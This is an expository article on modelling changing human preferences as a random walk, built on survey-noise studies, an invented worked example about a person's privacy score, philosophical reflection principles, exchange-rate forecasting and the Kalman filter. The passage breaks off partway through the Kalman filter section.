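# Modelling Changing Human Preferences as a Random Walk

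## Changing preferences, noisy answers and the random walk

A random walk model of preference change represents a person's preference as a number that moves by a small random amount at each time step and is equally likely to rise or fall. Political scientists use the model to track judges' leanings over their careers, and builders of recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) use it to track customers' tastes. Changing preferences are also a problem in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want, because a system fitted to someone's old answers keeps acting on their old preferences.

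*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems and shifting preferences, collects evidence that preferences change with the stages of life, the passage of time alone and a person's own choices. An observer recording the person's answers usually sees none of these causes, so they expect some change but cannot predict its direction.

### A hidden number behind the answers

An observer can only infer a person's preferences from their actions, such as the stars they give a film, the box they tick or the option they choose. Researchers usually model a preference as a hidden number that these actions reveal with some error.

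In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered a person comparing two samples of handwriting. Each sample makes an impression of quality somewhere on an inner scale. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever sample makes the higher impression at that moment. The same judge can therefore prefer sample A in the morning and sample B after lunch without any change in standards. Thurstone wrote that the scale "is at best an artificial construct".

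Votes work the same way. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give each justice of the US Supreme Court a hidden position θ (theta) on a line from liberal to conservative. In case k the justice votes to reverse the lower court when

α_k + β_k θ + ε > 0

Here α_k is the case's general pull towards reversal, β_k is how strongly and in which direction the case divides justices by their position, and ε is a random disturbance specific to that vote. A single vote provides little information about θ, but the Court decided about 70 non-unanimous cases in an average term, which together provide much more.

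A changed answer can come from a change in θ or a different draw of ε, and the second source is large. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents contradicted themselves, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. It is unlikely that nearly a quarter of these people changed their minds in a couple of minutes, so most of that 23% must be response noise, meaning variation in the answers while the preference stays the same.

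In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), people rated the same film trailers several times, and their ratings also scattered around a central value.

Real change and noise are harder to separate when both may be present. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, more often when the trade-off was harder. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared that person's models. Of the 404 participants, 55 gave relatively unstable answers but had relatively stable models, which is roughly what noise around a fixed preference would produce.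 For another 153, both the answers and the models were relatively unstable. Agreement between a person's models also tended to fall as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This fits a slowly changing preference. Still, Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone rarely show why a given individual's answers changed.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about what causes the noise. Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), attributed nearly all of it to vague questions. Jenke and King tested improved wordings of four questions and found no significant drop in instability, and they trace much of the noise to randomness in people themselves. King's summary of the work, *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, says that people have stable preferences which change "only with reason". The dispute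 doesn't matter much for the random walk, because the noise doesn't change θ whatever its source, and a change made for a good reason is still random to an observer who doesn't know the reason.

A more troubling objection is that people may have no single preference to measure. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people carry a mix of conflicting considerations on most political issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. We can still define θ as the average balance of those considerations, with answers scattered around it. But the way a question is asked can shift the answers in one direction. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country, but 73% said so when the interviewer had first asked about American reporters in Russia. Changing the order of such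 questions between two survey rounds would therefore produce what looked like a large shift in preferences. The model below assumes that noise averages zero, which is reasonable only if the questions are asked the same way each time.

### Ana's score

The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity itself. The normal distribution is the bell curve. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Its mean and variance describe it completely.

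Ana is an invented person whose preference for privacy over convenience is represented by a score. A positive score means she leans towards privacy, and a negative score means she leans towards convenience. Her score is currently estimated at +5. Her answers have response noise with a variance of 36, so a typical answer differs from her true score by 6 points.

Suppose her true score stays fixed at +5. A single answer will still fall below zero about 20% of the time, since zero is only 5/6 of a standard deviation away. If she is asked twice in quick succession, her answers will fall on opposite sides of zero about 32% of the time (2 × 0.20 × 0.80). With a true score of +15, this would happen about 1% of the time. So the rate of contradiction depends heavily on how close a person is to indifference, which fits the kidney study, where the hard comparisons produced the most reversals.

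### The walk itself

Now let the preference move. Write θ(t) for Ana's true score in month t and y(t) for the answer she gives. The model has two lines:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + η(t)

y(t) = θ(t) + ε(t)

Each step η(t) (eta) is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², called the step variance. The noise ε(t) is also normal with mean 0, and is independent of the steps. For Ana, σ² = 4, so a typical monthly step is 2 points.

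The two random terms behave very differently over time. A noisy answer in March has no effect on April. A step in March stays in the score, and every later step adds to it. After t months the total change is

θ(t) − θ(0) = η(1) + η(2) + … + η(t)

To get its variance, square the sum and take the average. The square contains each step squared, which averages σ², and it contains products of different steps, such as η(1)η(2). Those products average zero: the steps are independent, so two steps in the same direction (a positive product) are exactly balanced by two steps in opposite directions (a negative one). Only the t squared terms survive, and

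variance of the change after t steps = tσ²

A simpler walk makes this easy to check by hand. Each step is +2 or −2, decided by a coin toss, so its variance is also 4. After two steps, the four equally likely changes are +4, 0, 0 and −4, and their average square is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8, twice the variance of one step.

Typical distance is the square root of variance, so it grows as σ√t. It doubles only when the time quadruples, because many of the steps cancel out. Ana's typical change after twelve months is √48, or about 6.9 points, compared with 24 if all twelve steps went the same way.

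Suppose again that Ana's true score is exactly +5 today. Her preference will have reversed if her score becomes negative. After one month, the change has a standard deviation of 2, so a reversal requires a fall of more than 2.5 standard deviations, which has a 0.6% chance under the normal distribution. After twelve months, the same 5-point fall is only 0.72 standard deviations, and the chance of a reversal is about 24%.

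| Months from now | Typical change (points) | Range holding 95% of outcomes | Chance that the sign has reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.1 to +8.9 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.5 | −1.8 to +11.8 | 7% |
| 12 | 6.9 | −8.6 to +18.6 | 24% |
| 60 | 15.5 | −25.4 to +35.4 | 37% |

The last column approaches 50% but never reaches it. However much time passes, Ana is still slightly more likely to be on the privacy side, and the best single guess for her score is still +5, though that guess becomes less certain.

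These figures describe Ana's score at the end of the period. The chance that it has crossed zero at some point is higher. If the score moves continuously, that chance is exactly double, because every path that ends below zero must have crossed it, and a path that reaches zero is equally likely to finish above or below. This gives about 47% over a year, or somewhat less if the score is checked only at month-ends. These calculations treat the +5 as exact, but it is an estimate with its own error, which makes a negative score even more likely, especially in the first months.

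### What the step variance measures

For Ana, σ² is 4 squared points *per month*, and the number is meaningless without the unit of time. Since variances add, a step that is h months long has variance hσ². A yearly step has variance 48, and a weekly step has variance 48/52, or about 0.92, which makes a typical weekly move about 0.96 points. Standard deviations don't grow in proportion to time, so a typical move of 2 points a month does not equal half a point a week. With weekly steps of half a point, the typical yearly change would be only 3.6 points instead of 6.9.

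This rule also handles irregular gaps, which are normal when people answer whenever they like. Gultekin and Paisley (2015), in *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes*, model the tastes of people who rate films and multiply the step variance by the time since a person's last rating. *Streaming Recommender Systems* (2016) uses the same rule. Both describe the movement as Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk as its steps get shorter and more frequent while the variance per unit of time stays the same.

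The size of σ² also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying all of Ana's scores by ten raises σ² from 4 to 400, although Ana herself is no different. Yes-or-no votes have no units, so Martin and Quinn fix the scale by setting the noise variance to 1. The ratio of step variance to noise variance is the same on any scale. For Ana, it is 4/36, or one ninth.

If σ² = 0, the preference never changes, so old answers are as informative as new ones, and an observer with enough answers could estimate the preference as precisely as they liked. If σ² is very large, last month's score is almost no guide to this month's, and only the newest answer is useful. Martin and Quinn reject both extremes for judges. They consider fixed positions too strong an assumption, and they think positions that start afresh each term ignore the obvious continuity in how a justice thinks. They present the random walk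 as the middle ground.

### Noise, mean reversion and trend

Several other processes can produce a record that looks much like a random walk. With response noise alone, the preference stays put and only the answers vary:

y(t) = θ(0) + ε(t)

Noise and a random walk differ in how the gap between two answers depends on the time between them. Under noise alone, the difference between two of Ana's answers has variance 36 + 36 = 72, whether the answers are a day or ten years apart. If her preference also follows a random walk, the variance is 72 + 4t after t months. For answers one month apart that is 76, of which movement in her preference supplies about 5%, so a month-to-month change in her answers is almost entirely noise. For answers a year apart the variance is 120 and the share is 40%. Real change accounts for half only at eighteen months. As Zaller and Feldman point out, a single pair of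 interviews can't distinguish the two, because it covers only one time gap and so can't show whether the differences grow.

Mean reversion is the tendency of a score to move back towards a set point m, the level at which it would otherwise rest:

θ(t) = m + φ(θ(t−1) − m) + η(t), with φ between 0 and 1

Each month the score keeps only a fraction φ (phi) of its distance from the set point m and then takes a random step. At φ = 1 the set point has no effect, and the equation is the random walk again. Suppose Ana had a set point of +5 and φ = 0.9. Her typical change after two months would be 2.7 points, against 2.8 for the walk, a difference too small to detect from her answers. After twelve months it would be 4.4 against 6.9. It would then level off at 4.6, while the walk kept spreading. The two models therefore differ mainly in their long-run predictions, so testing whether real preferences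 return to a set point requires long-run evidence.

A walk with a trend has an average step μ (mu) other than zero:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + μ + η(t)

The variance around the expected path is still tσ², but the path now slopes. After t steps, the trend has shifted the expected score by μt, while the score's typical distance from the path is σ√t. Since t grows faster than √t, even a slight trend eventually moves the score much further than the random steps typically do.

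The word "drift" is ambiguous here. In probability theory it usually means this μ. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses it in that sense, for the average speed at which evidence for one of two options builds up in the moments before a choice. That drift is unrelated to preferences changing over months. In ordinary speech, and in much writing about preferences, drift is any slow change, with or without a direction. A random walk drifts by that definition, though a probabilist would call the same walk driftless. Gultekin and Paisley add to the confusion by calling the step variance the "drift parameter".

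The difference between the two senses of "drift" matters when reading criticism of the random walk model. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning methods for preferences that shift, calls continuous drift unrealistic because people settle down after a period of change. But by continuous drift it means a shift that continues forever at a constant rate, which is a trend. A random walk has no constant rate, so that part of the criticism doesn't apply to it. The point about settling down does apply, because a random walk never settles. For preferences, it is more convenient to use "drift" in the broad sense and "trend" when the average step is not zero.

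### Several preferences at once

Ana has more than one preference, and they may move together. Let θ(t) now be a list of scores. The equation of the walk stays the same, but the step is also a list, and a covariance matrix replaces the single number σ². This matrix is a square table with the step variance of each score on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of steps off the diagonal. The covariance measures how much two scores tend to move in the same direction.

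Say that the second score is Ana's willingness to pay for a service instead of seeing advertisements. It also has a step variance of 4, and its steps have a covariance of 2 with those of the privacy score:

| | Privacy | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | 4 | 2 |
| **Paying** | 2 | 4 |

The correlation is 2/4, or one half. After t months every entry is t times as large, so the correlation stays the same. Because the scores are correlated, we can use a change in one to estimate the change in the other. If Ana's privacy score has risen by 6 points since last year, the best guess is that her willingness to pay has risen by 3, even if nobody has asked her about it.

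The number of entries to estimate in the step covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of scores. Two scores need three entries, ten need 55, and a recommender system may have dozens of scores for every user. Gultekin and Paisley simplify the matrix by giving every score of a user the same step variance and every pair a covariance of zero, as does *Streaming Recommender Systems*. In Gultekin and Paisley, each film also has a list of scores that follow a random walk. The expected rating is found by multiplying each user score by the matching film score and adding up the results. A lower rating may therefore mean that the viewer has changed or that the film has dated.

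### Scales with a top and a bottom

An unbounded walk eventually leaves any fixed range. Ana's 95% range after five years runs from −25 to +35, which is a problem if the questionnaire's scale stops at 20. There are a few ways to handle this, and they give very different results in the long run.

One way to keep the walk within its limits is to put reflecting walls there. Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, study a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs wander, with changing taste and fashion among their motivating examples. They wanted a process that settles into a steady long-run pattern, which the unbounded walk never does, so they keep each payoff between 0 and 1 by reflecting it at the edges. A payoff of 0.95 that takes a step of +0.10 moves up 0.05 to the wall and back 0.05, ending where it began. Far from the walls this is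 an ordinary random walk, and the typical change grows as σ√t until reflections become likely. Close to a wall the average step is not zero, because steps that would cross the wall are reflected inward. In the long run the payoff is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval.

Another way is to apply the random walk to log-odds. If p is the share of occasions on which Ana picks the more private of two options, its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), can take any value, so they can follow an ordinary walk while p stays between 0 and 1. Equal steps in the log-odds then make unequal changes in p. A step of 0.2 takes p from 50% to 55%, but from 95% only to 95.9%, which seems right for someone whose mind is nearly made up. The long-run behaviour is stranger, because the log-odds spread without limit and p ends up close to 0 or 1 for almost everybody. With a typical monthly step of 0.2, more than half of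 the people who start at 50% would be above 95% or below 5% after fifty years. These effects matter little over a year or two if p is not near 0 or 1.

A model can also bound only the answers. Gultekin and Paisley let the hidden number behind a star rating take any value and divide the number line into five intervals, one for each number of stars. Once a viewer's enthusiasm reaches the top interval, it can keep growing, but the ratings stay at five stars and no longer show how far the preference has moved.

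## Reasons for taking the random walk as the default

Noise, mean reversion and trends can all produce records that look like a random walk, so choosing the walk as the default requires a reason. The five main arguments for it come from statistics, philosophy and economics. Some support the walk only as a cautious starting point, while others, if sound, would show that preferences really move this way.

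### Between fixed and fresh

Ana's attitude to privacy can change, but much of it carries over from one month to the next. The random walk allows for both, which is why Martin and Quinn chose it to model judges' preferences. It also has only one parameter, σ².

These premises exclude only the two extremes, a preference fixed for life and one drawn afresh every month, and many processes lie in between. Mean reversion is arguably a better compromise than the random walk. Suppose Ana's score varies around a set point with a fixed long-run variance, and each month she keeps a fraction φ of her distance from that point. Her score never changes if φ = 1, and is drawn afresh from the same distribution every month if φ = 0. The random walk never quite reaches that second extreme. With σ² = 10,000, an observer would be right to ignore Ana's old answers, as if each score were fresh, but her score would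 also typically move 100 points a month, taking it far outside any questionnaire's scale.

The random walk requires less knowledge about Ana than the mean-reverting model does. To use the mean-reverting model, an observer needs her set point and long-run variance, and can learn little about either from a few months of noisy answers. This argument therefore supports the walk as a simple choice for someone who has just met Ana.

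### Many small influences

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent quantities is close to normally distributed, almost regardless of how each one is distributed. Suppose that in a month Ana meets 100 small independent influences, such as a news story, an irritating login screen or a friend's remark. Each moves her score up or down by 0.2 points with equal probability, so each has a variance of 0.04. The month's total then has a variance of 4 and a nearly normal distribution, which matches the step in the model.

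This argument has four premises: the influences are many, none of them dominates, they are independent, and their effects last.

If one influence dominates, the variance can stay the same while the predictions change. Suppose Ana's score moves only when something dramatic happens. This has a 1% chance of happening each month and shifts her score by 20 points in either direction. Her monthly step still has a variance of 4 (0.01 × 400), but her score doesn't change in 89% of years. The chance that her +5 has turned negative after a year is under 6%, compared with 24% for the walk with normally distributed steps.

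The influences may not be independent if one event causes many of them. After a large data leak, the news, the login screens and the friends may all make a person value privacy more. If every pair of the 100 influences has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the monthly step rises from 4 to 43.6. The model can account for this with a larger σ², although the steps may no longer be normally distributed.

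The premise that effects last matters most, because it is the only one that makes the steps accumulate. If every effect fades by 10% a month, the same 100 influences produce mean reversion with φ = 0.9. If every effect is gone within the month, Ana's scores are independent draws around a fixed level. The monthly total of new influences is normally distributed whether effects last, fade gradually or disappear within the month. The central limit theorem therefore explains the bell shape of the steps, but we need evidence about how long changes last to tell whether they add up to a random walk.

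### Assuming as little as possible

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a density p(x) it is

H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for turning partial knowledge into a probability distribution. Among all the distributions that fit what you know, you choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would build in an assumption you have no evidence for.

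Suppose the observer knows only that Ana's monthly steps have mean 0 and variance σ². Let g be the normal density with that mean and variance. For any other density p with the same mean and variance,

−∫ p(x) log g(x) dx = ½ log(2πσ²) + (average squared step)/(2σ²) = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The result doesn't depend on the shape of p, and it equals the entropy of g. By a standard inequality, H(p) is never greater than the left-hand side, and equals it only if p is g. So the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. With Ana's variance of 4, its entropy is 2.11, compared with 1.94 for a uniform distribution.

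The same principle implies that the steps are independent. The entropy of a sequence of steps is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it reaches that sum only when the steps are independent. If the steps were correlated, the observer could partly predict one from another, but the observer has no evidence for such predictions. Preferences that change by independent normal steps with mean zero follow a random walk.

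The weakness is in what the observer is assumed to know. Suppose that, instead of facts about Ana's steps, they know that her scores vary around a set point with a variance of 20 and that scores in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. Maximum entropy then yields a mean-reverting process. Its monthly steps also have mean 0 and variance 4 (2 × 20 × 0.1), so it satisfies both constraints that led to the walk.

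The two processes differ in how their changes are correlated. In the mean-reverting process, each change has a correlation of −0.05 with the next and slightly weaker negative correlations with later ones. Detecting the correlation between neighbouring changes would take more than a century of perfectly measured monthly scores. Yet together these small correlations keep Ana's score typically within 4.5 points of her set point for ever.

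Observers often do know something about levels. Suppose the scores of thirty-year-olds have a standard deviation of 10, and each person then follows an independent walk like Ana's, with a yearly variance of 48. By the age of sixty, the standard deviation would be 39. If an observer knows that older people's views are not four times as spread out as younger people's, that fact belongs among the constraints, which then no longer lead to a random walk.

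### Changes a reasonable person could not foresee

Philosophers make the stronger claim that a reasonable person's preferences *should* change unpredictably. Suppose Ana's score is her best estimate, given everything she knows, of how much privacy is worth to her. If she could foresee that this estimate would be higher next month, she would have a reason to raise it today, and a reasonable person would do so. Her present estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

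A process with this property is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given all that is known now, is its present value. Every random walk with mean-zero steps is a martingale, but a martingale doesn't have to be a random walk, because the size of its steps can change over time.

For beliefs, the property follows from the rules of probability and is called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose privacy is worth +11 to Ana if a certain company leaks data and −4 if it doesn't, and she thinks a leak is 60% likely. Her valuation is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 4 = +5. She thinks next month's audit of the company is equally likely to raise her probability of a leak to 80% or lower it to 40%. Her valuation will then be +8 or +2, which still average +5. If both possible results would raise her valuation, her present one would be too low.

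Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, applied similar reasoning to values. A boy called Pierino regards one block as worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will regard one marble as worth three blocks. He is therefore willing to sell three marbles for one block now, and will be willing to buy them back next year for nine blocks. These trades would leave him with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could foresee when he made the first trade.

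Van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the argument on trades like these, and used the example of weather forecasting instead. If a forecaster says in the evening that there is a 50% chance of rain the next day, but every possible overnight update would lower that figure to below 20%, something is wrong with the evening forecast. His General Reflection Principle requires a person's current opinion to lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold.

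But van Fraassen's principle only requires a person's present score to lie within the range of their possible future scores, which is weaker than requiring it to equal the average of those scores. Suppose Ana's score rises by an average of 1 point a month, with random steps of typically 2 points around that trend. Her present score lies well within the range, so she satisfies the principle even though her score follows a predictable trend. The argument leads to a martingale only if it uses the stricter version with averages.

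In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) states a principle for desires called Desire Reflection. How desirable you find something now should equal your present expectation of how desirable you will find it later. His example is a person who would pay 10 cents today to switch the drink they will get in two days from orange juice to coffee, but knows that tomorrow they will pay 10 cents to switch it back. They could protect their money by refusing the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds something "deeply worrying" in the foreseeable reversal.

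### Tastes, sirens and moving hurdles

Arntzenius exempts changes of taste from Desire Reflection. You may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. The principle only forbids you to want a banana *for tomorrow's lunch* while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch. It therefore applies to preferences about a fixed event, whereas Ana's score records how much privacy she wants when she is asked. She could know, without inconsistency, that she will want more privacy once she has children.

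A reader's comment on *Desire Reflection*, a reply to Arntzenius, illustrates the same gap. A runner faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow the runner will have excellent evidence that the hurdles are easy to clear, but that is no reason to believe today's hurdles are easy.

The argument also assumes that desires behave like beliefs about what is good, which philosophers dispute. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as they expect it to be good. Many philosophers think David Lewis showed that this thesis is inconsistent with standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) finds a flaw in Lewis's argument but still refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. The thesis is plausible enough for Ana's opinion of a company's security, but much less plausible for a simple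 dislike of being watched.

Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that van Fraassen's principle is intuitively plausible but faces numerous apparent counterexamples, even for beliefs. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he foresaw that the sirens' song would change what he wanted, and he had no reason to adopt those wants in advance. Ana may likewise know that after a few weeks of tempting discounts she will hand over her data and think worse of herself for it. Her considered valuation may be a martingale while the preference she acts on is not, and an observer sees the latter in her choices.

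Arntzenius retreats to a weaker principle, that learning new evidence should not by itself produce a foreseeable change in desires. *Desire Reflection* argues that even this fails. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without the ticket, she could win only through an unlikely administrative error. She sensibly decides to buy it. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought the ticket, she learns only whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy it, since that would have saved her a dollar. So she can foresee that her desire will reverse, even though she has done nothing irrational.

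The counterexample depends on Mary's choice affecting whether she wins, which is what she later learns. It doesn't apply to Ana's valuation of privacy as long as what Ana learns, such as the result of the audit, doesn't depend on what she chooses.

Finally, someone else can sometimes predict a change that Ana can't. If she can't foresee its direction, neither can an observer who knows less than she does. But a company that has watched a million similar customers knows more, and may have seen that people who buy a first smart speaker usually care less about privacy a year later. It could then predict the direction of Ana's change.

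### Learning runs out

Even if we set all these objections aside and treat Ana as a perfectly rational learner about a fixed fact, her preference can't follow a random walk with constant step variance forever.

In the audit example, the two possible values of privacy are 15 points apart, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the variance of Ana's estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 × 15² = 54. After the audit it will be either 36 or 54, with an average of 45, so the expected fall is 9. Her valuation moves by 3 points in either case, so its expected squared movement is also 9. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that the expected squared movement always equals the expected fall in variance for a rational learner. Variance can't fall below zero, so the total expected squared movement over all future steps can't exceed the variance at the start.

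If Ana's uncertainty about what privacy is worth to her starts with a variance of 48, twelve monthly steps of variance 4 reduce it to zero. After a year she knows exactly what privacy is worth to her and has no reason to change her estimate again.

In practice the steps would shrink gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Suppose one noisy piece of evidence arrives each month, all of them equally informative, and the first produces a typical step of 2 points. By the twelfth month a typical step is about 1 point, and by the sixtieth about a third of a point. An observer who kept σ² = 4 would greatly overestimate how much Ana could still change.

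The step variance can stay constant only if new uncertainty keeps arising, for example because companies adopt new practices or Ana's own circumstances change. The value she is trying to estimate then changes over time, and her valuation is a martingale only if those changes are unpredictable. No principle of rationality guarantees that they are, so this has to be assumed or found in the data.

Real people depart from the ideal. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. For yes-or-no questions, such an excess means that beliefs tend to move back towards 50%, which makes their direction partly predictable. Errors in recording beliefs would also create an excess, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large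 to explain this one. In large sports betting markets, beliefs moved about as much as uncertainty fell.

People's beliefs about their own lives may be further from the ideal. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the same test to wage expectations in a nationally representative US survey and found that these expectations moved more than five times as much as uncertainty fell. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this.

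Dorst writes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that political beliefs also often change in predictable directions, because of ideological sorting. Dorst thinks such changes can be rational, while *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox view that they can't. A modeller doesn't need to take sides, because a predictable change contradicts the random walk whether or not it is rational.

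### The record of "no change" forecasts

The best forecast from a random walk is that nothing will change. In economics, some sophisticated models have failed to predict more accurately than this simple forecast.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three leading theories of exchange rates and several purely statistical methods. They forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies one to twelve months ahead, re-estimating the models each month as new data came in. The random walk did as well as any of them, even though the theories' forecasts used the true future values of quantities such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster could have had. Adding a trend to the random walk generally did not improve its forecasts.

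Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Rossi (2013) surveyed the literature and found that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the way forecasts are scored. The random walk without a trend was still the hardest benchmark to beat. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model fits the dollar very well in this century, after fitting poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and they attribute the improvement to better monetary policy. But fitting past movements is easier than forecasting, and the theories that Meese and Rogoff tested had also fitted the past reasonably well.

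The analogy between exchange rates and preferences is limited, mainly because traders tend to eliminate predictable changes in exchange rates. If they expected the yen to be 5% higher next month, they would buy it now and push the price up today. But if everyone who knows Ana expects her to care more about privacy next year, their expectation doesn't change how much she cares about it today.

Preferences are also harder to measure than exchange rates. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, so a "no change" forecast just repeats the last figure. Ana's last answer has a noise variance of 36, so repeating it would be a poor forecast of her true score. A "no change" forecast for her has to start from an estimate that combines many answers.

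A detailed theory of why people's preferences change may explain past changes well but predict new ones no better than the assumption that preferences will stay the same. The only way to find out is to compare the two on data that wasn't used to develop either one.

### A good baseline and a true description

A baseline model is a simple model that a more complex one must outperform to be worth using. It doesn't have to be true to be useful for this comparison.

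Suppose Ana's preference returns to a set point, with φ = 0.9 and a long-run variance of 20. An observer who knew the set point exactly would forecast better than one who used the random walk, but the observer has to estimate it. If the estimate is wrong by d points, the error adds d²(1 − φʰ)² to the average squared error of a forecast h months ahead. Using the random walk instead adds 20(1 − φʰ)². So at every horizon, the random walk forecasts better on average, even though it is false here, whenever d² is greater than 20, or d is more than about 4.5 points. With answers as noisy as Ana's, an error of that size is quite possible in the first few months.

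The opposite mistake is to reject a theory because it can't forecast better than the walk. *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* argues that this test is too strong, since standard theories of exchange rates imply that changes should be hard to forecast. It also finds a possible flaw in Meese and Rogoff's method of supplying a model with the true future inputs, which is that rewriting the model in an algebraically equivalent form can make its forecasts look arbitrarily better or worse. A correct theory of Ana's preferences could also fail to forecast better than the walk. If her views on privacy depend entirely on which scandals reach the news, and nobody can predict the scandals, the theory can explain each change only after it happens.

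The distinction matters most over long periods. The random walk implies that Ana's score will typically change by 49 points over fifty years, and its success as a baseline over a few months is no reason to believe that figure.

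## Tracking a changing preference from noisy answers

The starting estimate for a "no change" forecast has to combine many of Ana's answers. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, but the older ones describe a preference she may no longer have. The Kalman filter calculates how much weight to give each answer. *The Kalman Filter*, a textbook chapter, introduces it with the same two equations that describe Ana's score, a random walk and a noisy observation of it. If the steps and the noise are normally distributed, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

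### One month's update

The filter stores only the current estimate of Ana's score and the variance P of that estimate's error. Suppose the estimate is +5 and P is 10.2. A month later, Ana answers −5.

The observer first allows for the month that has passed. Ana's score was equally likely to rise or fall, so the estimate stays at +5, but the step has added to the uncertainty:

V = P + σ² = 10.2 + 4 = 14.2

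Next comes the gain K, the share of the gap between the new answer and the old estimate by which the estimate moves. The new estimate's error will be (1 − K) times the old error plus K times the noise in the answer. These are independent, so with R for the noise variance, the variance of the new error is (1 − K)²V + K²R. This is smallest when

K = V/(V + R) = 14.2/50.2 = 0.28

The estimate then moves by 28% of the 10-point gap, from +5 to +2.2. Ana's answer favoured convenience, but the estimate still favours privacy because most of the gap is probably noise.

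Finally, the uncertainty shrinks, because the observer has learned something:

new P = (1 − K)V = 0.72 × 14.2 = 10.2

The new P also equals K × R. The calculation of P doesn't use Ana's answer, so the observer could have worked out a year ago how uncertain they would be today. For the same reason, the filter's uncertainty is the same after a very surprising answer as after an expected one.

If Ana skips a month, the observer does only the first step, so the estimate stays the same while its variance grows. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) describes the same behaviour in sports ratings when a player isn't playing. After three months without an answer, V would be 22.2 and the gain 0.38, so Ana's next answer would count for more than usual.

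### The gain settles down

An observer who knows nothing about Ana has to accept her first answer as it stands, which is a gain of 1. The gain then falls as the estimate improves:

| Monthly answers so far | Gain | Typical error (points) | Typical error if her preference never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
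| 12 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To find where it settles, call the final gain α and write q for σ²/R, the ratio of step variance to noise variance. The variance after each answer is αR, and a month later it is αR + σ². Putting this into the formula for the gain and dividing through by R gives

α = (α + q)/(α + q + 1)

which rearranges to α² + qα − q = 0. The positive solution is

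α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

For Ana, q is 1/9, so α is 0.282. The remaining variance is 0.282 × 36 = 10.2, so the typical error is 3.2 points.

The error stops at 3.2 points instead of falling towards zero, because each month's step adds 4 to the variance and each month's answer removes 4. More years of monthly answers wouldn't reduce it further, but weekly answers with the same noise would bring it down to about 2.3 points. Clearer questions also help. Halving the typical noise from 6 points to 3 would halve the error for a fixed preference, but it would only reduce Ana's from 3.2 to 2.1.

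Allowing for a typical error of 3.2 in the estimate of +5 raises the chance of a negative score next month from 0.6% to about 9%. The chance after a year rises only from 24% to 26%, because most of the uncertainty over a year comes from future steps.

### Old answers fade

Once the gain has settled, each new estimate is 0.28 times the new answer plus 0.72 times the old estimate. The old estimate was built in the same way from the answer before, and so on back to the start. Written out in full,

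estimate = α × [y(t) + (1 − α) y(t−1) + (1 − α)² y(t−2) + …]

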